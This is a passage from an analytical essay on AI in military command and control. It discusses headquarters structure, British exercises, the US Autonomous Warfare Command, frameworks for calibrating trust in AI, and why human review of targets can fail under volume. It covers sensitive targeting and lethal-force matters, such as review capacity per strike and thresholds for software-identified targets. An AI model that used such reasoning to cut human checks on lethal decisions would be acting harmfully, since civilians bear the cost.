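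A headquarters could build the same division into its software by having the brigade's screen show companies and open a platoon's video only when someone enters a reason. The general may have a good reason to intervene, such as knowing about a refugee column that the platoon cannot see. A record of these interventions would show whether seniors were adding information or just taking over.

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, proposes a way to centralise and delegate at once. Commanders and their staffs would train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations before a war, then install them at every subordinate headquarters. A unit that lost contact would still have a far more detailed version of the commander's intent than the usual five-paragraph order gives. Hinote tentatively reserves for people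 the decision to go to war, the general decision to use lethal force, and the decision to stop early. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto.

Giving subordinate headquarters the same algorithm is a serious answer to the problem of broken communications, and in Ashby's terms it gives each of them a larger set of responses. But they all get the same set, so any weakness in the algorithm affects every headquarters at once. A veto is also a weaker check than an approval, because the strike goes ahead if the officer is too busy to respond. Hinote expects algorithms to go wrong when they are first used in real combat. One might, for example, use up scarce advanced weapons too quickly because it has miscalculated the chance of success. His safeguard is a staff trained to notice such errors and correct the algorithm while the fighting continues, a role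 he calls "inside the loop". This works only if subordinates understand the commander's intent independently of the software that is supposed to embody it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe the choice in terms of decision rights, meaning who may decide what. They find that most forces combine central and distributed rights, and think that growing volumes of data are shifting practice towards distributed rights. They also consider how far machines can satisfy the principles of mission command, such as mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role. When an order no longer fits the situation, a subordinate officer has a duty to use initiative. A force must decide in advance whether an AI agent should do the same or stop and ask.

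*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recommends deliberately switching between central and local decision-making to suit the mission. That seems right, provided someone announces each switch. Otherwise, a company commander who doesn't know whether brigade has taken control of the drone overhead may wait for an order that never comes.

### What the British trials found

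Britain has tried one of the more radical designs. A 2017 Ministry of Defence concept note described a Standing Joint Force Headquarters organised around four functions: understand, design, operate and enable. Intelligence would largely fall under "understand" and logistics under "enable", while planning and execution would still be separate, under "design" and "operate". The headquarters later went back to the numbered J1–J9 branches. Balis and O'Neill do not explain why, but one likely difficulty is that every headquarters it dealt with still had those branches.

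In Exercise Joint Protector 2021, a headquarters used AI decision-support tools in a complex operation below the threshold of open war. It began with a layout meant for high-intensity fighting and had to change to one better suited to working with other agencies. According to Balis and O'Neill, this exposed weaknesses in the J1–J9 staff structure. The exercise is reasonable evidence that the layout of a headquarters should follow its mission. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI on structure, since the headquarters might have needed to reorganise for civilian partners even without the AI tools.

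A thought experiment at Britain's Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs the country's overseas operations, suggested that automatic summaries and language processing could replace large numbers of intelligence staff. The 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade Combat Team then tested the idea on an operational deployment and shortened parts of its planning process tenfold. Balis and O'Neill learned this from an interview with the British Army's chief data officer, and they give no measure of whether the plans were as good.

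The tenfold speedup applied only to parts of the process, so the whole process would speed up by less. If those parts had taken five hours of a ten-hour process, they would now take half an hour and the whole would take five and a half hours, which is less than twice as fast. If they had made up 90% of the work, the whole would be about five times faster. The remaining time would mostly go on meetings, judgement and waiting for other people, and structural reform could shorten only some of that.

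More recent exercises have added to the pressure for change but have not shown which layout is best. NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of expertise on command and control, cites Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia as an example of what happens to land forces that fail to adapt to digital threats. The centre calls for additions such as spectrum-monitoring teams and cyber support elements. In a direct test of headquarters design, two differently organised staffs would work through the same scenario with the same AI and with errors planted in the data. Umpires would record how long each staff took, how many errors it caught and who caught them.

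Experiments also have to overcome resistance from the people whose jobs they threaten. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, about working with autonomous systems. They argue that a new technology's success depends partly on whether it fits what officers already believe about war. In 1940 French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could attack with them and stuck to defensive plans. British reformers have had a similar problem on a smaller scale. More than four years after the 2017 concept note, Balis and O'Neill found little progress on some of its proposals, and little exploration of new structures beyond small groups of enthusiasts.

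### The people a redesigned headquarters needs

Commanders will spend more time defining the problem. In 2022 Balis and O'Neill judged AI very good at working within a given frame and poor at inferring what is left unsaid. They gave a civilian example from efforts to track AIDS in Africa, where the standard model counted people's total sexual contacts, although the number of different partners mattered more. Better arithmetic would not have corrected that. Models have improved enormously since 2022, but the commander still chooses the question. A commander who asks for the quickest way to destroy six bridges may get an excellent plan for doing so, even if the purpose is to delay an enemy column by two days and blocking one road would be enough.

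Commanders also have to challenge the AI's output. Balis and O'Neill advise them to act with confidence when data and intuition agree, and to look further when they don't. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles, felt that something was wrong and waited. The warning was false. In an AI-enabled headquarters, however, a commander's intuition may come from an earlier AI-written briefing, in which case its agreement with an AI ranking proves very little. Writing down a first judgement before opening the ranking would prevent the ranking from influencing it.

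Data and model specialists need the authority to stop the use of an AI product. Headquarters already invite outside experts, but Balis and O'Neill observe that experts can be present without being included. Civilians at exercises such as Joint Protector often see a plan only after the military planners have finished it, when it may be too late to change. The same will happen to a data scientist who holds the rank of captain and has little part in the discussion. One solution is to bring specialists in when the staff first analyses the mission, and to let them attach to any AI product a warning that only the commander can override.

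Every model in use should also have a named owner. Otherwise J2 and J6 will each assume that the other looks after it, J2 because the model is software and J6 because J2 uses the results. The owner would know which version is running, which tasks the force has cleared it for and where it tends to fail. If a vehicle detector works well in open desert but badly in orchards, the owner would restrict it to open ground when the front moves into farmland, and tell every cell that uses it. The owner needs a deputy on each shift, because the front may move at night. The commander still decides whether to strike despite the detector's weakness.

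As the rest of a headquarters speeds up, the shortage of legal advisers gets worse. US forces struck about 340 targets a day on average in the Iran campaign. If legal review took ten minutes per target, which is more than a bridge needs but too little for an apartment block, it would take 57 hours a day, or five lawyers working 12-hour shifts with almost no breaks. A force without enough lawyers has to decide which cases get a full review. Lawyers should also see how engineers have translated the rules of engagement into software settings, since a mistake there affects every case.

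### Training, careers and working without the AI

Few officers now have this mix of skills. Balis and O'Neill use industry's idea of the "pi-shaped" leader, who combines a military specialism with a working knowledge of data. They report anecdotal evidence that British Army career managers steer numerate officers towards procurement, and that the majors chosen for staff college are often in the bottom quarter for numeracy. If that is still true, the officers most likely to command an AI-enabled headquarters are among the least prepared to ask what a 70% confidence score means.

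British officers could start joint professional education earlier. They usually begin in their mid to late thirties, whereas many Australian officers study a largely joint syllabus at their defence academy from the beginning. Balis and O'Neill also want shorter, modular courses that civilians can attend, and exchanges with technology companies. Lucas and colleagues add that, besides recruiting skilled people, the Ministry of Defence must change how it rewards and keeps them.

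Smaller headquarters make it harder for officers to gain experience. A year of watching drone footage is tedious, but it teaches an officer what an ordinary village looks like at seven in the morning. If software takes over this work, the next generation of intelligence chiefs may never learn that. Balis and O'Neill therefore want smaller headquarters to keep some posts that give people this experience, even though an efficiency review would probably cut them. They also recommend moving key people less often, or managing a senior team as a unit, because armed forces tend to post people elsewhere just as their team begins to work well.

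Reversionary procedures, the practised ways of working without the AI, depend on the same skills. Balis and O'Neill consider them essential because AI can fail and because an enemy can deliberately undermine a staff's trust in it. Hinote thinks returning to human-only command in battle is unacceptable because the loss of speed would leave the unit worse off. He is probably right about faults that the staff understands and can correct. But when nobody knows what is wrong, the staff cannot correct it, and continuing at full speed means acting quickly on bad information.

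A staff needs options between using its AI systems fully and shutting them all off. Imagine that at two in the morning the map shows a friendly battalion in a lake. The watch officer declares the map unreliable, and the staff goes back to the last printed copy, which is four hours old. Units report their positions by voice in a fixed format. Missile defence continues because it uses separate sensors. The headquarters suspends strikes that depend on the map unless an observer can see the target. Analysts accept only as many target nominations as they can check by hand. The model's owner looks for the fault, and the staff starts using the map again once its positions match the units' voice reports.

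These measures will not work if a staff first tries them in a crisis. The staff has to practise them without warning, for long enough that the printed map goes out of date, and commanders have to accept that they will achieve less during the exercise. The umpires should check how quickly the staff noticed the fault and whether it could still produce a lawful and workable order. A staff that can do this also has less to fear from reporting a suspected fault, because it can keep working with the software switched off.

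### Russia, China and the new US autonomy command

Russia has shifted its priority from building one comprehensive automated command system to developing tactical software for specific tasks, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The main example is Svod, which combines data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports for commanders and forward units. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an analysis from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes Svod as less centralised than the joint systems that Western countries have tried to build.

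Russian command has traditionally been rigid and centralised, and Project Ploughshares cites officers' inability to make timely decisions in individual engagements as one motive for Svod. Better software may give those officers a clearer picture, but it won't make them willing to act without permission. Spreading decisions across a network also creates problems, including blurred responsibility and more places where an enemy can insert false data. The case shows that a force can adopt a tactical tool before redesigning its command structure, but not yet that Russian units make better decisions as a result.

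In a top-down reorganisation in April 2024, China dissolved its Strategic Support Force and set up a separate Information Support Force to run military networks. The reform changed who provides information to commanders, but a headquarters could delegate either more or less under the new structure.

The United States is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its remit is narrower than AI in command and control. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an approved mission of leading DOD in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This means getting large numbers of cheap drones and other robots into use under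 one four-star headquarters.

DOD first tried lighter arrangements. The Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put two existing drone organisations under a single manager's oversight but left their staff where they were. In April 2026 US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own regional body for autonomous warfare (U.S. Southern Command, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In June, Novelly's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reported that senators had since proposed a full combatant command under a four-star officer in their version of the annual defence bill.

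The new command is still mostly a plan. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields. DOD plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operating capability by 1 October. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure whose passage was in doubt. A month later, a senior Democrat on defence spending said that Congress was out of time to pass one, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026).

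A specialist command could help with some of the problems above. Robotics career fields would let people stay with the technology instead of rotating out of it, and one headquarters could track a fault across many units. But a specialist command would not automatically make it clearer who is in charge. The Army created its own autonomy command in October (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*), and every service is to set up a component command as well (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). If a recognition model on a widely used drone proves faulty, several headquarters may have a claim to the problem, and one of them needs clear authority to ground the drone everywhere.

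Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and DOD is seeking powers over acquisition. An organisation that buys drones and promotes their rapid use has less reason to agree when a tester asks for another month. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, so legislators have a chance to insist on independent testing. But the officials leading the project wrote in the November memo that, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

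## How trust in the whole command system is built

When the owner of a faulty vehicle detector tells a headquarters to stop using it, the officers on duty have to believe the warning and trust that the commander will support them if they delay a strike because of it. Adding the owner's post to the organisation chart does not ensure that anyone will act on the owner's warnings. Balis and O'Neill expect conservative institutions such as armies to need reassurance before they accept radical changes to their headquarters. But reassuring people is a mistake if the system does not deserve their confidence.

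### Trust and trustworthiness

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on someone or something that might let you down, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing you depend on. An armed force can easily have one without the other. For example, officers may trust a detector because a famous company made it, even though it often mistakes local farm vehicles for rocket launchers.

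Some researchers object to using the word "trust" for software, which has no motives and so cannot betray anyone. Balis and O'Neill use a less demanding definition: people trust an AI system if they have positive expectations of its behaviour, whatever they think about its intentions. That definition works for the software, but motives still matter in the organisation around it. A supplier may keep quiet about a fault to protect a contract, and a commander may blame an analyst for a delay that turned out to be unnecessary.

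Trust is *calibrated* when people rely on a system as much as its performance on the task at hand justifies. Relying on it more than that is *over-trust*, and relying on it less is *under-trust*. Suppose a vehicle detector is right 95% of the time in open desert and 60% of the time in orchards. A staff that accepts every detection over-trusts it in the orchards, while one that rechecks every detection by hand under-trusts it in the desert and loses hours it could have spent on the orchards.

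Trusting a system too little can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Balis and O'Neill give the example of NASA, which was so worried about its early Mars rovers failing that it had large teams of engineers micromanage them and left much of their autonomy unused.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that the research literature treats trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, not when the two match by luck. If analysts rely on a good detector because the general likes it, they will keep relying on it after it gets worse. Researchers therefore usually vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure whether people's reliance on it changes. A headquarters could do the same in an exercise by degrading the detector without telling the analysts and seeing whether they check its output more.

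A questionnaire cannot replace such a test. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which people playing commanders rated their trust in a "DefenseAI" and an "OffenseAI" from 1 to 5. A rating shows how a player feels about the AI, but the experimenter needs other evidence to know whether the AI deserved that trust.

*CRiDiT* (2026), a civilian study, tried to track whether people's trust in AI was well calibrated at each step of hiring, financial and legal tasks. Of 144 steps, it classed 55 as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated. Non-experts over-trusted the AI on 20 of 27 financial steps but under-trusted it on 12 of 18 legal ones. These counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and their method classes the start of every session as under-trust, so the counts don't measure how often such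 errors naturally occur. But the contrast between financial and legal tasks suggests that telling a whole staff to trust AI more, or less, would be wrong for some of its tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

### The five trust points

Balis and O'Neill identify five "trust points" where people need an appropriate level of trust. The table shows what each could involve in a headquarters.

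| Trust point | Who has to trust whom | Useful evidence | What can break it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | The public, the armed force and its users trust those who chose to use AI for this purpose | Published limits, and a record of keeping to them | Using the system for something else |
| Data | Analysts trust the people who collect, label and store the data | The source and age of each entry, and spot checks | Stale entries, or false ones planted by an enemy |
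| Process | Operators trust the developers and the people who run the software | Tests in similar conditions, and answers from the developers | An unannounced update |
| Output | Commanders trust the result and the staff who present it | The record on the same kind of question | A confident answer that proves wrong |
| Organisational ecosystem | Everyone trusts the others to do their part and to correct mistakes | Cases in which someone stopped a strike and the commander backed them | Punishing the person who raised a doubt |

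Deployment trust depends on more people than the users. A supplier's staff can end a project that its military customers want, as Google's employees did in 2018 when they forced the company to withdraw from a military contract. Inside the forces, resistance may come from senior officers, who joined long before AI was common, but Balis and O'Neill warn against attributing too much to age. An Australian artillery officer's account to Neads and colleagues supports this warning. The officer said that no officer above captain would touch the army's battle management system, the software that shows where units are, and attributed this to a lack of training.

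People may also withhold trust for reasons unrelated to performance. Neads and colleagues cite research showing that American controllers who direct air strikes from the ground consistently prefer a plane with a pilot in it to a drone. A pilot on board has something to lose and feels an obligation to the troops below, so a better drone wouldn't change the controllers' preference.

Trust in data is harder to establish than trust in hardware or software because data are harder to test. Ministries classify their data inconsistently, and open sources are worse. A headquarters knows which of its radars produced a track, but a video of a convoy on social media may be a year old, or an enemy may have staged it. A retired French colonel told Balis and O'Neill that French forces were looking at bringing civilian intelligence agencies further into their operational headquarters, partly to gain confidence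 in the data. An analyst could then ask the agency's representative where a report came from.

One way to build process trust is to require explainable software. Balis and O'Neill doubt that this requirement can last, because it restricts armed forces to simpler models. They suggest that rigorous testing may be enough to justify using a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. They also extend process trust to the people who enter the software's data and handle its results. A system with a well-tested model could therefore still lack process trust if a tired operator regularly enters coordinates in the wrong format.

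Output trust is hard to build in a fast-moving battle because people tend to trust what they can predict, but a good system changes its recommendations often. Commanders may take these changes as a sign that the system is unreliable. Balis and O'Neill respond with an argument from Bonnie Muir, a researcher on trust in automation, that operators need to be able to estimate how predictable a machine is. In practice, a screen might display "route changed because the bridge at the ford is down" so that the commander can tell an adjustment from a malfunction.

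*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which showing people a model's confidence scores helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions that people and AI made together. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration. In another of the studies, people made more accurate final decisions when the model's confidence scores were inflated, probably because they had been ignoring good advice and the higher scores pushed them to take it. Inflating scores would be a poor policy for a headquarters, since it helps only while the advice is better than the staff's own judgement, and officers who discovered it would have reason to doubt every score.

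Balis and O'Neill consider the organisational ecosystem the hardest point and probably the most important. Two stories that Neads and colleagues heard from Australian officers show how it can go wrong. On Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2017, a brigade commander who was personally committed to the battle management system did not realise that his staff were still working in the traditional way and using the system as a sort of PowerPoint presentation for his benefit. In the other story, an officer complained that the army was putting users' confidence in its networks ahead of the networks' security by avoiding robust tests that might reveal weaknesses.

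### Do the five points multiply?

According to Balis and O’Neill, the five points are "multiplicative", so that zero trust at one point means zero trust overall. If each point has a value between 0 and 1, the rule is:

overall trust = deployment × data × process × output × ecosystem

The framework gives no numbers, so suppose for illustration that a staff's trust is 0.9 at each of the five points. Multiplying the five values gives an overall trust of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, well below any one of them. If the staff then discovers that an enemy has been feeding it false reports, and its trust in the data falls to zero, overall trust also falls to zero, however high the other four values are.

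Under this rule, improving the weakest point raises overall trust the most. With four points at 0.9 and one at 0.3, overall trust is about 0.20. Adding 0.1 to the weak point raises it to 0.26, compared with 0.22 if the 0.1 is added to a strong point. This supports Balis and O'Neill's complaint that data quality and explainability get most of the attention while the organisation gets little.

The rule is hard to defend as arithmetic. Nobody has measured the five values, and the usual questionnaires, which run from 1 to 5, have no zero. The result also depends on how one divides trust into parts. If someone split process trust into trust in the software and trust in its operators, both at 0.9, the result would fall from 0.59 to 0.53 even though nothing in the headquarters had changed. The points also overlap. A staff that doubts the data will usually doubt the output, so multiplying them counts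 the same doubt twice.

A command system can still be useful when people have no trust in one part of it. A logistics officer may have no faith in how a program plans routes and still use the route it proposes after checking each bridge on the map. The officer can do this because the route is easy to verify.

A more serious problem is that trust raises the score whether or not the system deserves it. A staff that fully trusts a detector running on corrupted data scores 1, the highest possible value, and is in more danger than a sceptical staff that scores 0.59. Balis and O’Neill know that over-trust is dangerous and repeatedly call for an "appropriate" level of trust, but their formula has no term for what is appropriate.

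Multiplication makes more sense for trustworthiness, because careful processing usually cannot make up for false data, and a correct answer does little good if the organisation ignores it. A headquarters would do better to use the five points as a checklist. At each point, it could ask how heavily the staff relies on the system and what evidence supports that much reliance. If analysts accept nearly every report from a source that nobody has checked for a month, the remedy is to check the source and trust it less until then.

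### How trust spreads

Most people don't know how a mobile phone works but trust it because it has worked before. Armed forces are slow to develop the same familiarity because they seldom fight. A financial trader can learn within a day whether an algorithm's advice was good, but a commander may wait months to see the effect of a decision, and by then many other things have influenced the outcome.

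Exercises can build trust in a command system, but they can also destroy it. On a British Army exercise described by Neads and colleagues, limited bandwidth meant that a new battle management system showed out-of-date locations for some friendly units. The staff began frantically verifying every unit's position by radio, then abandoned the system for paper maps. Their distrust was partly justified because some positions were wrong, but they gave up the correct ones too, probably because they could not tell which were which. If the screen had shown the age of each position, they could have kept using the recent ones and radioed only the units whose positions were old. People also tolerate mistakes less from machines than from other people, so they may not trust a system again after it makes them.

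Respected sceptics can be more persuasive than enthusiasts. Balis and O'Neill report that BT used an AI decision-support tool to help replace the UK's telephone network, and that the work went best when BT's longest-serving engineers worked with the AI and data experts. These engineers knew the network better than anyone and might have been expected to distrust the tool. By contrast, most people working on military AI in 2022 already favoured it, so their colleagues could learn little from their confidence.

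Contact with developers also builds trust. The French procurement process lets some units deal directly with the companies that build their AI. A sergeant who has met the developer can call to ask why the software mistakes greenhouses for hangars. The developer also learns what the unit needs, which may make the software more trustworthy.

People can also come to trust a machine through someone they know. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed, which helped restore confidence. Balis and O'Neill, who heard the story from the same French colonel, call this transitive trust because the soldiers trusted the supervisor and therefore the machine.

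The jumps were weaker evidence of the machine's reliability than they seem. Even if one parachute in a thousand were faulty, an alarming rate, the supervisor would have about a 90% chance of surviving 100 jumps (0.999¹⁰⁰). The jumps were excellent evidence about the supervisor, though, because someone who might have to use any of the parachutes has every reason to maintain the machine and report its faults. Choosing the parachute at random also matters, because it stops the supervisor from picking one that an expert has checked.

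An equivalent is hard to arrange for a targeting system, because no developer runs a comparable risk from a bad target list. A force could still ask developers to work shifts in the headquarters and answer for the software to the people who use it.

Trusting an AI system because someone else vouches for it becomes less reliable as the system spreads. In 2022 British defence had a few fairly simple AI tools, and their users had often helped to build them or knew the people who had. The Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, and very few of them can know its developers. A new user may trust it because a colleague does, and the colleague may be relying on an instructor who once met an engineer. The new user's trust is then based on almost no information about how the current version performs. Even a user who knows a developer can have outdated information, because staff change posts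 and developers update their models.

Balis and O'Neill recommend sharing positive stories from exercises and operations to spread trust faster. This is risky advice. Suppose a detector does well in fifteen exercises and badly in five, and a newsletter reports only the fifteen. Readers will trust the detector more than it deserves and will not know when to be careful. Reports of the five failures would be more useful because a unit about to fight in orchards, for example, needs to know if the detector failed there.

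Trust in colleagues takes time as well. Balis and O'Neill cite research suggesting that members of new teams can build it faster by showing early that they are competent, share information, return support and decide with integrity. Neads and colleagues cite evidence that trust grows more slowly in new teams that are physically dispersed, even when electronic communications are good. The small, scattered headquarters that would best survive an attack may therefore need more rehearsal.

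People tend to stop thinking about a system once they are used to it. Balis and O'Neill suggest preventing this "trust and forget" habit with a standard of "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rules for keeping aircraft airworthy throughout their service.

### Trust between allies

Most large Western operations involve a coalition, whose members may disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making its autonomous machines work together, but has not decided whose rules they should follow. Two allies may share one chain of sensors and weapons but have different national thresholds for allowing lethal action.

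One country's drone might find a suspected launcher within range of another country's artillery. The first country might allow an attack once the software identifies the target with 80% confidence, while the second requires a person to identify it by sight. Under the stricter rule, the launcher may escape and hit the first country's troops, but under the looser one, the second country's gunners would fire on evidence that their own government considers inadequate.

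Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in a machine-readable form before the allies put a shared system into service. Allies would then discover their disagreement in a meeting rather than during an attack. But a declared number may be less precise than it looks, because 80% confidence can mean different error rates in different models. Governments may also hesitate to write down their limits. Balis and O'Neill want them to explain their uses and safeguards to allies without telling adversaries how to neutralise the systems. An enemy who knew the second country's rule, for example, could keep launchers under nets.

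Unequal access adds to the strain. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that AI adoption is uneven across European NATO countries and that the United States dominates both the industry and military use. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government decides which allies may use the AI models most capable of cyber operations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An ally that cannot use an American model cannot test it, so if it receives a warning that the model produced, it has to rely on the Americans' trust in the model, much as the parachutists relied on the supervisor's trust. The ICDS brief concludes that European allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States. That would give them their own results to compare with American ones, at considerable expense.

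### Pfaff's case for judging "fit"

All five trust points assume that someone can find evidence of whether a system deserves trust. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026), a philosopher and retired US Army colonel, argues that the usual evidence is not enough for some of the most important military questions. Pfaff starts with a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley, dispersed too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. A soldier can confirm from the sensor data that the vehicles are there, but it is much harder to confirm why they are spread out. They may be a feint or may be protecting air defences nearby.

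Pfaff explains this difference using terms from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A *puzzle*, such as whether an object is a tank, has a right answer that more data and computing power can help find. Predicting enemy intent and proposing courses of action are *mysteries*, which have no objectively correct solution. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

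Evaluators usually decide whether to trust a model by assessing its reliability. They check that it works correctly, handles varied conditions and has a good record, and they ask experts to judge its assumptions. Pfaff accepts this approach for classifiers, which sort images into categories. But he thinks that for mysteries, past performance offers little assurance about a new situation.

Pfaff also argues that greater reliability can make the whole team worse, because people stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails and lose the skills they would need to correct it. He cites Zerilli and colleagues, who conclude that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. This is true in some cases but is not a general rule. Suppose one system errs once in ten cases and an alert staff catches 90% of the errors, while another errs once in a thousand cases and its complacent staff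 catches none. The first lets through ten errors per thousand cases and the second lets through one. The more reliable system is then more dangerous only if each of its errors does more than ten times as much harm, for example by affecting a hundred targets at once.

Pfaff would instead judge whether the whole system of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment well enough for the commander to understand it and adapt. He divides fit into three kinds and proposes thirteen measures for them. The system's explanations are *abductive*, meaning that the staff infers the most plausible account of incomplete evidence and then tests it.

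*Representational fit* is about the picture that the system presents. The picture should be accurate, have the right level of detail and show how uncertain it is. The headquarters should also be able to produce it with little power and few radio emissions, which an enemy can detect. In the valley, the staff would ask whether the display makes the odd spacing easy to notice or buries it among many less important alerts.

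To assess *inferential fit*, staff would score each hypothesis on whether it explains the evidence, is consistent with what they already know, reflects current conditions and gives the commander enough to act on. For example, the hypothesis that the enemy is feinting might explain the spacing but conflict with intelligence that the enemy has no other force nearby to benefit from a feint.

*Adaptive fit*, which Pfaff treats together with the quality of the system's output, covers decisions and learning. The staff would ask whether decisions achieved their aim, whether new information changed the system's assessment, and whether anyone reconsidered the goal. They would rescore every measure each cycle and track the trend. If fuel trucks joined the vehicles in the valley and the system still labeled them a feint, its score should fall.

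### Can anyone measure fit?

Some of the measures are straightforward. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1-score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged items that are real anomalies) with *recall* (the share of real anomalies that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If there are 100 real anomalies and the system flags 120 items, of which 80 are real, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1-score is 0.73. Calculating recall requires knowing about the 20 anomalies the system missed, which is possible in a test with known answers but rarely in a battle. The F1-score is also an ordinary measure of reliability, so this part of fit depends on the approach that Pfaff wants to move beyond.

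The scores for explanations are harder to rely on. Pfaff would have operators identify competing hypotheses and judge how well each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. This is useful because it makes people write down the alternatives. But the scores are still opinions, and the AI helped shape how the people giving them see the valley. A second group who had seen only the raw reports could score the same hypotheses, and a large gap between the two sets of scores would be a warning.

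One standard Pfaff adopts, *cognitive resonance*, could reward the wrong behaviour. It measures from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Software that always recommended what the general already wanted would score close to 1. Pfaff warns that basing trust on agreement with human experience can reinforce people's biases. A headquarters that used this measure would also have to record how often the system changed the commander's mind, and whether each change was an improvement.

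Scores may also look good in every cycle while a decline goes unnoticed. Pfaff describes the prehistoric Natufians, who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and so hunted males, choosing the largest. Each hunt brought in plenty of meat, but over time the gazelles became smaller until the herd was no longer much use as food. Similarly, a staff that makes good decisions with AI every week could be losing its ability to work without it.

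Pfaff concedes that a full assessment is possible only after a decision has been carried out. He also asks whether anyone could know that a system fits when the environment keeps changing. He answers that a commander doesn't need a perfect fit, only a better one than the enemy's, and compares this to predators, which don't have to catch everything they chase. The comparison doesn't suit a targeting staff very well, because a staff that misidentifies a farm may kill the people living there, whereas a predator that fails only misses a meal. Being better than the enemy at finding launchers would not excuse those deaths. Pfaff wants systems to take account of legal and ethical constraints, but none of his thirteen measures directly counts harm to civilians.

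Forecasts are also easier to test than he suggests. If analysts predict that an enemy brigade will cross a river within 48 hours, the staff can check two days later. If the staff records each forecast as a probability, it can calculate a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the brigade crosses and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. After a few hundred forecasts, the headquarters would have a fair idea whether the analysts, the AI or the two together forecast best.

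That method is limited too, because a war may not supply hundreds of comparable cases and an enemy who learns what the model predicts will do something else. It also cannot show whether a different plan would have worked better, because nobody can observe the outcome of a plan that wasn't used. Pfaff is right that no reliability score is available for that kind of question and that the best one can do is judge how the staff reasons.

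Civilian research on trust calibration also depends on known outcomes. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator of when a person should delegate a decision to AI rather than decide alone. The indicator improved results on data from earlier experiments, where the researchers could score each decision, but they had not yet built it into a live decision-support tool.

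The fit of a human-machine team therefore cannot replace the reliability of its models. Pfaff's commentary calls for a "pivot" from reliability to fit, while the monograph presents fit as a complement to existing approaches, which is easier to defend. A headquarters could use his questions to review how its people and software work together. But a detector that is wrong 40% of the time in orchards should not trigger strikes there unless someone has confirmed the target, even if the team using it scores well for fit.

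## Why human review can fail, and how to strengthen it

Asking a person to confirm a target helps only if that person can find mistakes. Reviewers may have too little time for each case, and adding reviewers fixes only that problem. Even with enough time, they may defer to the machine, receive the case after the software has ruled out better options, or check the software's conclusion against the same faulty data that produced it.

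### How many cases can a staff review?

US forces struck about a thousand targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing that many targets in a day would take 500 hours of work. That would require 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 people working 12-hour shifts, before allowing for leave and illness.

If the software starts producing 5,000 cases a day and the staff stays the same size, the 21 reviewers have a combined 30,240 minutes a day, or about six minutes per case. Six minutes is enough to read a summary and watch a short clip, but not to call another cell and wait for an answer. Keeping the 30-minute review would take 105 people on duty.

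Even at a thousand cases a day, the 21 reviewers have only four spare hours a day between them. If 100 extra cases arrive one evening, they add 50 hours of work, which would take the staff more than 12 days to clear. No commander would wait that long, so reviewers would start to hurry well before the daily average reached 5,000.

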